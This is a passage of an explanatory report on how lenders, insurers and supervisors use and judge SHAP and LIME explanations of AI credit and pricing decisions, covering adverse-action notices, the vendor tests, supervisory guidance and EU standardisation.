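Grouping inputs can also change the main reason. Suppose a larger model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each adds 4 points of risk while debts add 11. Debts are the main reason when each input is ranked separately, but late payments overtake them when the three are added together to make 12. The applicant would probably find the grouped version more informative. However, a bank that groups the three inputs before calculating their contribution may get a figure other than 12, so the staff have to decide when to group as well as what to group.

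Blattner and colleagues ask how much information a lender loses when it compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs into four reason codes. The toolkit cannot measure this loss, because the compression happens in the lender's own table, which pairs each input with a code. Even if the SHAP value for "worked 14 months in present job" is accurate, the notice will be inaccurate if the table pairs that input with a code for insufficient income.

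### The CFPB's two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, concerned lenders whose models are hard to explain. The CFPB (2022) confirmed in its press release that these lenders must still give specific reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, notes that this applies even if the lender cannot identify the reasons from the model.

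Blattner and colleagues report that the circular also reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that only approximate the model. It did not specify which test a bank using a tool such as SHAP had to run, or what result would be good enough.

In September 2023, the CFPB released Circular 2023-03, which dealt with the last step, the choice of words. In the version printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders may not rely on the sample form's checklist if the reasons on it are inaccurate or too vague. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender saw her profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would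 likely need to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this would reduce compliance burdens, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows both circulars as withdrawn.

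The underlying duty still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The circulars mostly restated existing rules. Under Regulation B, for example, lenders already could not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form when the real one was missing. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal: an end to liability for disparate impact (neutral policies that hit one group harder), a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes.

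Lenders lost the agency's worked examples and its reminder to validate explanation tools. The commentary on notices has no such reminder. A lender whose tool gives wrong reasons still breaks the law, but it no longer has a CFPB document that identifies the tool as a source of error. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce ECOA, so the duty still has enforcers when the CFPB is less active.

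Some states have different requirements. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or new account, and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A SHAP chart cannot meet that duty by itself because it is meant to pick out the few inputs that mattered most. Colorado's disclosure would include an error in the hundredth-ranked input, which a list of four reasons would leave out.

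Refusal notices remain contentious at federal level. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets said an AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignored the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The same month, the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies in unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A notice might accurately name rent history as the reason for a refusal without revealing that it acted as a proxy.

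### Testing the vendors' tools

Blattner and colleagues tested commercial and free explanation tools against the rules for consumer lending, and knew of no other public, independent test of this kind. The seven companies that took part were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers masked the companies' identities in the results, so a lender cannot use the study to choose between vendors. JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable centre were among the funders.

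Each company received the same four models, trained on American credit records from 2009 to 2017. Two were simple: a logistic regression, which works much like a scorecard, and a small neural network. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used hundreds of inputs. The researchers then picked 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default, according to the XGBoost model, was above 10%. They treated these applicants as refused and asked the companies for the four inputs most responsible for each refusal.

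Of the five companies that supplied answers to this task, three ranked inputs by raw SHAP values, one ranked them by absolute SHAP values, and one used LIME. The researchers added four free versions, pairing SHAP and LIME each with raw and absolute rankings.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests of faithfulness. In the *nearest-neighbour test*, they looked for the other applicant most similar on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In the *perturbation test*, they altered the four inputs, generally in the applicant's favour, and checked whether her predicted risk fell below 10%. They compared both results with those for four inputs picked at random.

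| Model and method | Neighbours the model would accept (lower is better) | Applicants it would accept after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models, raw SHAP | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, raw SHAP | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | 2% |

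On the complex models, raw SHAP clearly passed, while LIME did little better than chance. Changes based on LIME often made the "improved" applicant look riskier. The SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size also did worse than those using raw values, and for one of them 24% of neighbours would have got the loan. On the logistic regression, LIME did much better and beat SHAP on the perturbation test, perhaps because a straight-line approximation suits a simple model.

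The free tools did about as well as the companies' own. Tools of the same kind differed much less from each other than raw SHAP differed from the rest. A lender paying for a product built on SHAP may be getting good support and convenient software, but this study gives it little basis for expecting more accurate reasons.

Tools that passed these tests still gave different answers. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two raw SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of the four inputs they named. Blattner and colleagues then sorted the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, which is closer to what a notice would show, and agreement rose to 2.25 out of four. They conclude that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears after accounting for related inputs. The tools did tend to pick correlated inputs, but an applicant who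 received a notice based on each tool would still find that nearly half of the reasons differed.

The tools did worst at telling people how to get approved within a year. American law does not require such advice, but the European Court suggested something similar. The companies proposed an average of eight changes per applicant under the logistic regression, and the model would have approved 80% of applicants after those changes. Under XGBoost, they proposed an average of 62 changes, and the approval rate was 36%. The most successful tool reached 98%, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per person. About a quarter of the changes proposed under XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had observed in a year, so refused applicants could not follow such advice.

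The researchers also tested whether explanations help lenders reduce disparities between racial groups. Some tools identified inputs linked to the disparities, but removing the few most strongly linked barely improved fairness and made predictions significantly less accurate. A faithful explanation of an unfair model may therefore not show a bank how to fix it. Automated searches that included fairness from the start worked better.

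The researchers could not test how inputs are translated into reason codes, because the credit bureau that provided the data had hidden some input names and few of the companies offered to do the translation. The results support the claim that a well-used SHAP tool finds relevant inputs, but they give no evidence on whether the sentence the applicant reads in the notice is accurate. The models were also less refined than those lenders use.

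### How far practice has converged

The best figures on adoption come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. 118 firms responded, 50 of them UK banks. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. These categories overlap, since averaging SHAP values over many cases is one way to produce such a ranking.

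More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so SHAP's popularity does not mean that firms rely on it alone. The survey also counted firms rather than models, so a bank with fifty AI systems could count towards the 64% by using SHAP on just one. Firms themselves rated 62% of their AI uses as having low importance. The figures therefore show that SHAP is familiar across the industry, but not how often firms include it in their records of important decisions.

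In the same survey, 46% of firms using AI or planning to within three years reported only partial understanding of their AI, and 34% reported complete understanding. If every eligible firm answered both questions, at least about 17 had an explanation method but only partial understanding. Those firms may simply have reported their understanding honestly. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses. Running SHAP on a supplier's model gives a bank a chart of what drives the output, but not the training data or the reasons for the design.

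FinRegLab's participants show a similar pattern on the supply side. They could use whatever method they thought best, and four of the five that supplied reasons chose SHAP. This is a tiny sample of companies that volunteered, but it suggests a lender who looks beyond the free library may end up buying the same method with a different interface.

### Why firms choose the same tools

Compliance teams have an obvious financial motive to use the free library, and the FinRegLab results suggest that it doesn't give them worse reasons. Firms' existing models also push them towards SHAP. Gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, made up 32% of AI uses in the British survey, far more than any other type of model. TreeSHAP explains them quickly and without random sampling.

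Cloud suppliers probably add to the effect. The three most-used cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named in the survey. If these are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, most firms have had easy access to a Shapley-based tool, and they may not need a new contract or security review to use it.

It is harder to document whether firms choose methods because auditors know them or because other firms use them, since the survey did not report firms' reasons. But compliance officers have a clear incentive to choose a common method. An officer who picks an unusual one has to defend the method as well as the model. If she picks SHAP, the auditor has probably seen it before, and if it later proves unsuitable, many of her peers will have made the same mistake. She would have this incentive even if a better tool were free.

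SHAP's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, because firms have reasons to settle on any tool that is free, convenient and familiar. Those reasons don't imply that SHAP is a bad choice.

### When firms' habits become the standard

Three bodies of research on other kinds of compliance suggest how such a habit could come to define the law. In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that programmers of risk and compliance software interpret the law when they turn it into automated checks. He added that the resulting numbers can hide uncertainty and that staff may trust them too readily. He drew on the products then on sale, research into people's deference to automated systems, and the failures of risk management before the 2008 financial crisis. His account of how this could happen is persuasive, but he does not measure how often it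 does. In lending, the person who writes the table of reason codes is in much the same position as Bamberger's programmers.

*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues, analysed roughly a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The study recorded whether judges mentioned structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them, which meant taking their existence as a sign of compliance without asking if they worked. Deference became more common over time. The rulings cannot show how many of the procedures were useless, so some of the deference may have been harmless.

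Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed people who work on privacy and studied the vendors that sell compliance products. He found that firms and vendors often reduced broad legal duties to records they could produce, such as assessments, policies and audit trails. Interviews are better evidence of how people understand their jobs than of whether regulators accept the results, which is the part of the theory that matters most for SHAP.

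The early stages of Edelman's process are visible in lending, where firms have adopted a common tool and vendors sell it as a way to meet legal duties. The evidence does not include a line of rulings or examination findings in which officials accept a SHAP chart without asking whether it is accurate. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely where judges had to rule on things they could not observe directly, and judges cannot directly observe a model's reasons. But an expert can rerun a lending model with altered inputs, which is impossible with a company's handling of harassment complaints. Regulation B also requires accurate reasons rather than a procedure. A court that wanted to check the chart's accuracy would therefore have both a legal basis and a practical way to do it.

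### The case for a shared tool

Defenders of convergence can point out that examiners review many firms with limited staff. If each bank invented its own explanation method, an examiner would need to learn the method before judging the model, and a small lender might be unable to build one. With a common tool, the examiner can learn once what a baseline is and why the sign of a SHAP value matters, then ask every bank about both. Researchers can also concentrate on finding the faults of a few methods. FinRegLab's finding about absolute values is useful to thousands of lenders because so many use SHAP.

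FinRegLab's tests strengthen this case because they don't require agreement on the true reasons for a refusal, and a bank could run them on its own model and applicants. An examiner could ask what share of near-identical neighbours the model would accept, and how that compares with inputs picked at random. The examiner would learn more about the quality of a bank's reasons from either figure than from another bar chart. Blattner and colleagues offer their approach as a starting point for regulators, because existing oversight gives lenders little guidance on choices that greatly affect performance.

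A shared tool also spreads mistakes. If many banks copy the same code with the same unsuitable baseline, their files will look consistent, and an examiner could mistake that consistency for accuracy. The remedy is to standardise the tests along with the tool, so that each bank has to show that its reasons perform better than random ones on its own model. Even then, the notices sent to applicants could differ. Two banks can use the same SHAP version and baseline, find that the same input drove a refusal, and still give applicants different reasons because their staff wrote different tables for translating inputs into reasons. An examiner who wants to know what applicants were told has to read those tables, which the SHAP library does not produce.

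## How supervisors' guidance names the tools and limits them

An examiner who has read the bank's chart and its table of reason codes still has to decide how much they prove. Published guidance refers often to explainability but helps less with this decision than those references suggest. Insurance supervisors have gone further than most. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) brings together the national bodies that oversee insurers. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) names SHAP and LIME, gives examples of how insurers might use them, and warns about relying on them. Insurers answer to their national supervisor, not the IAIS, so the advice takes effect only where a supervisor follows it.

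### Explanation tools as a condition of use

The IAIS says supervisors "should require" insurers to be able to explain the results of their AI systems, especially where those results matter to customers, solvency or legal duties, but it is flexible about the method. An insurer could use only simple systems, or limit complex AI to checking and refining a traditional model. It could also deploy a complex system, provided it uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside it.

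Because the IAIS wrote "could", a supervisor cannot use this paper to justify making SHAP compulsory, and an insurer cannot use it to claim that running SHAP is enough. The IAIS adds that even state-of-the-art tools have limitations that insurers need to consider and document, including limitations with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

Some systems may be too complex to explain to the desired level, for example because they combine images, audio and text. Insurers should then consider other safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. The IAIS's fallback is to consider a simpler model, which would apply to almost every insurer that relies on explanation tools, because the IAIS accepts that these tools have limitations. But an insurer can consider a simpler model briefly and still keep the complex one.

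The IAIS treats feature importance as evidence, the second of the three degrees of acceptance (mention, evidence and sufficiency). It expects supervisors and auditors to need much more information than a customer does, including feature importance, how the insurer collected its data and why it made its technical choices.

The paper comes closer to treating SHAP as sufficient when the reader is a customer. In the IAIS's sample message to a policyholder, driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her vehicle 30% and her location 20%. The message is easy to read, but it leaves out whether each factor raised or lowered the price. Suppose the average premium is £500 and three drivers have these SHAP values:

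| Driver | Driving history | Vehicle | Location | Everything else | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +£40 | +£30 | +£20 | +£10 | £600 |
| B | +£40 | −£30 | +£20 | −£10 | £520 |
| C | −£40 | −£30 | −£20 | −£10 | £400 |

If the insurer calculates the percentages from the size of each value and ignores the sign, all three drivers receive the same message. Driver B does not learn that her car saved her £30, and driver C may think her record counted against her. The percentages would still be confusing if the insurer kept the signs, because driver B pays £20 more than average and her driving history would have an "impact" of 200%. The insurer could avoid the problem by giving the amounts in pounds and naming the baseline. The IAIS repeats in a footnote to its examples that the tools have technical limitations, but the customer would see only the message.

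The IAIS's example for a customer service chatbot is stranger because it gives no reason for the chatbot's answer. The message gives the chatbot's confidence in the answer as 85% and offers a human agent. That figure is useful because an insurer can test it by counting how many answers given with 85% confidence turn out to be right.

Other advice in the same paper calls for evidence that a SHAP chart cannot supply. The paper says that, for certain high-risk uses, insurers should regularly document the causal relationships a system implies so that managers can challenge them. A SHAP value for postcode shows how far the postcode moved the premium in the model, but not whether the model has picked up dangerous roads or the ethnic make-up of the area. The IAIS warns that address, job and shopping habits can together track ethnicity or gender without the programmer noticing, and it suggests applying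 fairness measures to the results in high-risk cases. An insurer that follows all of this advice will have outcome tests on file as well as charts.

### Official catalogues and case studies

Public bodies that publish lists of AI tools mostly mention SHAP and LIME without going further. In *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research non-profit, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed a sample of "AI governance tools", which range from questionnaires and process guides to software. They concentrated on tools that governments and international organisations used, promoted or catalogued. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic in such uses. At least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue did the same.

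The three measures were SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law for spotting discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, an employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.6, and anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Kaye and Dixon objected to "off-label" uses, borrowing the medical term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. An example is a government outside the United States building the four-fifths rule into a general test of AI fairness.

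We cannot tell from the 38% figure how many governments advised firms to use SHAP, because it combines tools that mention a measure with tools that run it, and two explanation methods with a hiring rule. The sample was also small, and the research ended in October 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Kaye and Dixon's point about responsibility has held up better. They argued that a body that publishes a catalogue acts as a gatekeeper and should check the quality of what it lists. Adding a warning to each entry about what the method cannot establish would partly address this and take the publisher little effort.

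A British government website also lists a vendor's case study. Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* describes speeding up SHAP calculations for credit models with processors that Nvidia sells. The page opens with the OECD's definition of explainability, which is about helping people affected by an AI system understand its results, and then presents SHAP as a popular way to explain AI decisions. A compliance officer can therefore cite a government website for a claim that Nvidia wrote.

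Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper on official guidance about explainability, call for policymakers to go beyond better labels and challenge post hoc explanations themselves. The evidence on lending doesn't support going quite that far. In FinRegLab's tests, raw SHAP values identified relevant inputs far better than chance, so a rule against all post hoc methods would discard some useful evidence along with the bad.

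### Why bank rules ask most of the least explainable models

Bank supervisors usually address explainability through *model risk management*, the rules and routines by which banks document, test and monitor the models they rely on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the guidelines of the few national authorities that have them and found that only a couple mention explainability. The rest imply it, because a board cannot challenge a model it does not understand, and an independent validator cannot judge whether a model is sound if nobody can describe its logic.

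The guidelines in their review differ most over models that a bank finds hard to understand, often because an outside supplier built them:

| Country | Guideline | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve and OCC, April 2011 (since replaced) | For suppliers' models, banks may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency, November 2021 | Validation of a supplier's model may have to rest on the best available information |
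| United Arab Emirates | Central bank, November 2022 | A supplier's model that the bank does not fully understand is not fit for purpose |
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority, May 2023 | A lack of explainability counts towards a model's complexity |
| Canada | Draft of Guideline E-23, November 2023 | Validation should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model |

A SHAP chart of a supplier's credit model would count differently under each of these. In Japan, it could be part of the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, it would probably not provide the full understanding that the central bank demands. Under the Canadian draft, its adequacy would depend on whether the relevant people understood it, which a validator would have to find out.

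Banks also have to rate each model's risk and check the riskier ones more often and more intensively. Complexity and importance to the business both raise the rating. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard for small loans and a large neural network for mortgages. The neural network gets the higher rating, partly because nobody can readily explain it, and the higher rating brings stricter demands for explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that, "somewhat ironically", the guidelines make explainability matter more for the models that lack it.

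Supervisors should look hardest at models that are both important and obscure. But when a bank cannot meet the stricter demand at all, its staff have a strong reason to produce something that resembles an explanation, and a free software library lets them do so within a day.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations that supervisors should bear in mind when they receive such a document. The explanation may not match what the model did. A small change in the data may produce a very different explanation. An explanation that holds for some cases may fail for the wider population. There is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. And a misleading explanation can look plausible.

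They cite earlier research for each point and did not test any bank's model themselves. The fourth point also needs qualifying, because FinRegLab's tests were useful without an agreed measure.

One study they cite found that post hoc explanations work poorly in adversarial settings, where the person giving the explanation and the person reading it want different things. The methods are ambiguous and open to manipulation, and they do not yield a single true set of reasons. A bank under examination has a motive to choose the baseline that makes its model look best, even if most banks would never act on it, while a developer debugging her own model has no such motive. Evidence that developers find SHAP helpful is therefore a poor guide to how well it works for examiners.

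Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model, because one may be insufficient. An examiner who receives all the results can ask about any disagreements, such as those between SHAP and LIME. Requiring several methods would help much less if a bank could run six and submit only the result it preferred, so the rule should also require banks to report every result.

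### Approving a model despite a weak explanation

A supervisor can also decide that an explanation is inadequate and approve the model anyway. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for allowing this in limited circumstances. They suggest that supervisors could first make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs across widely differing scenarios. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard, provided that the model falls only a little short and the supervisor considers how risky its use is.

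In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards, including continuous monitoring, closer human oversight, and frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, some of them run by outsiders. A "circuit breaker" would stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if a flaw appeared.

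Models that determine a bank's required capital, meaning its own funds that absorb losses, are harder to accommodate. A bank generally wants to hold less capital, while its supervisor wants it to hold enough, so an error in the bank's favour may go uncorrected for a long time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain kinds of risk, or imposing a stricter *output floor*. A floor stops the requirement from falling too far below the result of a standard formula, whatever the bank's own model produces.

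In a hypothetical example, the standard formula requires the bank to hold £100 million, but its AI model calculates a requirement of £60 million. With a floor of 70%, the bank must hold £70 million. A stricter floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain raises that to £85 million. The supervisor can apply either floor without understanding the model. The stricter floor also gives the bank a financial reason to use a model it can explain, since it could then hold £15 million less.

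The case for waivers depends on complex models being clearly better, which is often in doubt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complex models are reliably more accurate, and Microsoft's interpretable model performed about as well as complex ones in the company's own tests. If the simpler model does as well, the bank has no improvement to justify the missing explanation. Advocates of waivers reasonably reply that their proposal would require the bank to prove the improvement first. They also argue that a ban would deprive banks of tools that might manage risk better.

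A waiver would not help with an American refusal notice, because relaxing a supervisory standard for managing models would not change the lender's statutory duty. The proposal is also some way from becoming policy, and the paper gives only its authors' views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements or the committees that set global standards. However, some of the practice already exists. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk.

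### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance for American banks, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which reproduces the joint text, also replaces a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk.

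The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face "supervisory criticism" for doing so. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for lacking a SHAP chart. A bank that has one still cannot cite the guidance as proof that the chart is enough.

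The passage most relevant to toolkits covers *conceptual soundness*, the part of validation that deals with a model's design and assumptions. A validator can ask whether the theory behind a traditional economic model makes sense, but a model made of several hundred decision trees has no such theory. The agencies accept that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical in some cases. They do not specify which measures, so a validator could reasonably count SHAP results among them and submit them as evidence of conceptual soundness.

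Other parts of the guidance make it harder to stop there. Validation also includes *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's predictions with what happened, and continued monitoring once the model is in use. The agencies want "effective challenge" from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A SHAP chart may give those experts something to challenge, but it doesn't show whether applicants with a predicted default risk of 31% defaulted about 31% of the time.

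The agencies' definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Kernel SHAP arguably fits because it uses sampling and regression, so a cautious bank could validate the explanation tool as a model in its own right, much as the CFPB's withdrawn circular had advised. The table that converts inputs into reason codes would probably fall outside the definition, which excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A mistake in that table can put a false reason on thousands of notices, but the guidance on models gives the lender's staff no particular reason to check it.

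The largest exclusion, set out in a footnote, is generative and agentic AI. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks, such as sending payments, with limited human direction. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers an XGBoost model that a bank uses to assess a credit applicant, but not a language model that summarises the same applicant's bank statements.

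Explainability remains a concern for the systems the agencies excluded. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note from May, quotes an OCC risk report that puts "lack of explainability" first among the governance challenges of advanced AI. The three agencies also planned to ask for public comment on how banks should manage the risks of AI models.

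### What examiners may ask about newer systems

State regulators' umbrella group then published a playbook of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported on 16 September in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them too small for the April guidance. The playbook also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

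Examiners may first ask where the bank uses AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), a bank that answers "nowhere" could still have to produce its inventories of software and suppliers, its list of approved tools and its records of recent changes. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or staff may be using a chatbot without permission. SHAP can't help find these uses, because an analyst has to know that a model exists before explaining it. For a small bank that buys most of its software, a complete inventory may well reveal more risk than a SHAP chart of a model the bank already knew about.

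The OCC published the federal framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. "Super intelligence" means what earlier rules called artificial intelligence, plus its "rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC took the term from an executive order, and the framework covers fairly ordinary uses, such as credit decisions and customer service. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Because the April guidance already covers other models, the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

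The OCC's supervisory framework has no legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the Chief National Bank Examiner, James Gallagher, signed the accompanying bulletin. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no expectations for banks, which need not even use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), repeats this disclaimer but adds that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. A compliance team that reads the alert will probably prepare for those points, so the framework can still shape banks' files.

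The OCC's approach to risk may push banks away from explanation charts. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, explainability is one of nine factors that could affect how a bank classifies a system's risk. Others include whether anyone can reverse the decision, how far the system acts alone and what it has permission to do. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, even though a person could read the agent's rules in a few minutes.

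That example shows a weakness in using explainability as a general measure of safety. A bank can explain the simple agent perfectly and still lose money when it pays the wrong supplier. Limits on the agent's permissions and a person with the power to stop it would prevent the loss. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Either may need some explanation of what the system is doing, but it would be of little use unless they have the authority and time to act on it.

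Explanation still matters when an AI system makes decisions about people. Morrison Foerster's summary notes that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and that AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. If a bank uses a language model to refuse loans, the enforceable duty to explain a refusal still comes from Regulation B, because the April guidance does not cover the model and the November framework is not binding.

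### From guidance to examiners' decisions

Supervisors say in guidance what they may ask, but not what will satisfy them. American examination reports are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether an examiner accepted a SHAP chart, rejected it or did not look at it. A bank's competitors cannot learn from the result either, and may keep copying a practice that an examiner has already criticised at another bank.

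Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA looked at what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. A SHAP chart can help identify the drivers, but it does not show how the application behaves under different conditions. FINMA therefore used the kind of evidence a toolkit produces but did not treat it as sufficient, at least for decisions that firms had to justify to others.

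The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners left more to judgement. For models whose soundness was hard to evaluate, it called for deciding whether the level of explainability suited the model's use.

Much therefore depends on what the examiner knows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will have to train staff to understand the explanations firms submit, and that this is "no trivial task" even for models that are simple by design. In a survey they cite, financial firms said explainability was the AI issue they raised most with supervisors, so such staff are already needed. An examiner who hasn't learned how SHAP works may take the chart's order of reasons as settled and not ask which applicants the bank used as the baseline.

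## How technical standards turn methods into a route to compliance

A technical standard could spare examiners some of this judgement by setting out in advance what evidence a firm must produce. In the EU, a firm that follows certain standards is also presumed to meet the law until a regulator shows otherwise. Guidance does not have this legal effect. No standard with that effect covers explanations yet, but a European committee is drafting two that could.

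### Guidance, certificates and harmonised standards

Standards bodies issue several kinds of document, which firms can use in different ways. A *guidance document* describes good practice. A firm can follow parts of it and cite it in its records, but the document contains no test to pass or fail. The main guidance document on explanations is TS 6254, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together.

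A *certifiable standard* sets requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A certificate shows that an auditor found those routines in place, but it isn't evidence that a particular SHAP chart matches a bank's model.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to add detail to a law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it creates a *presumption of conformity* with the law, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. Firms may still meet the law in some other way, but they then have to show that they comply.

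An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had considered the standard for the quality management duty in Article 17 and found it unsuitable. The standard and the Act differ in their overall objective and in what they mean by "risk". ISO standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A firm could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect harm to the people its model refuses.

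### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, is the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole process:

1. **Request.** The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023 and revised the request in June 2025. It covers ten areas, including transparency and human oversight.
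2. **Draft.** The bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the text. Commission officials attend as observers and comment on drafts, but they do not write them.
3. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies collect comments. People who belong to no standards body can also comment, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out. ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.
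4. **Vote.** The national members vote on the final text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, shows that the vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
5. **Review and citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the law. It cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, and the standard took effect on 14 October.

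The process took almost three and a half years. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Only the last step creates the presumption, and even standards bodies can get this wrong. On 23 July, twelve weeks before EN 18286 took legal effect, BSI, the British standards body, announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a presumption of conformity. The mistake probably did little harm, because the duties on high-risk systems had not begun. Once those duties begin, a compliance team that makes the same mistake about a transparency standard could rely on protection it does not have.

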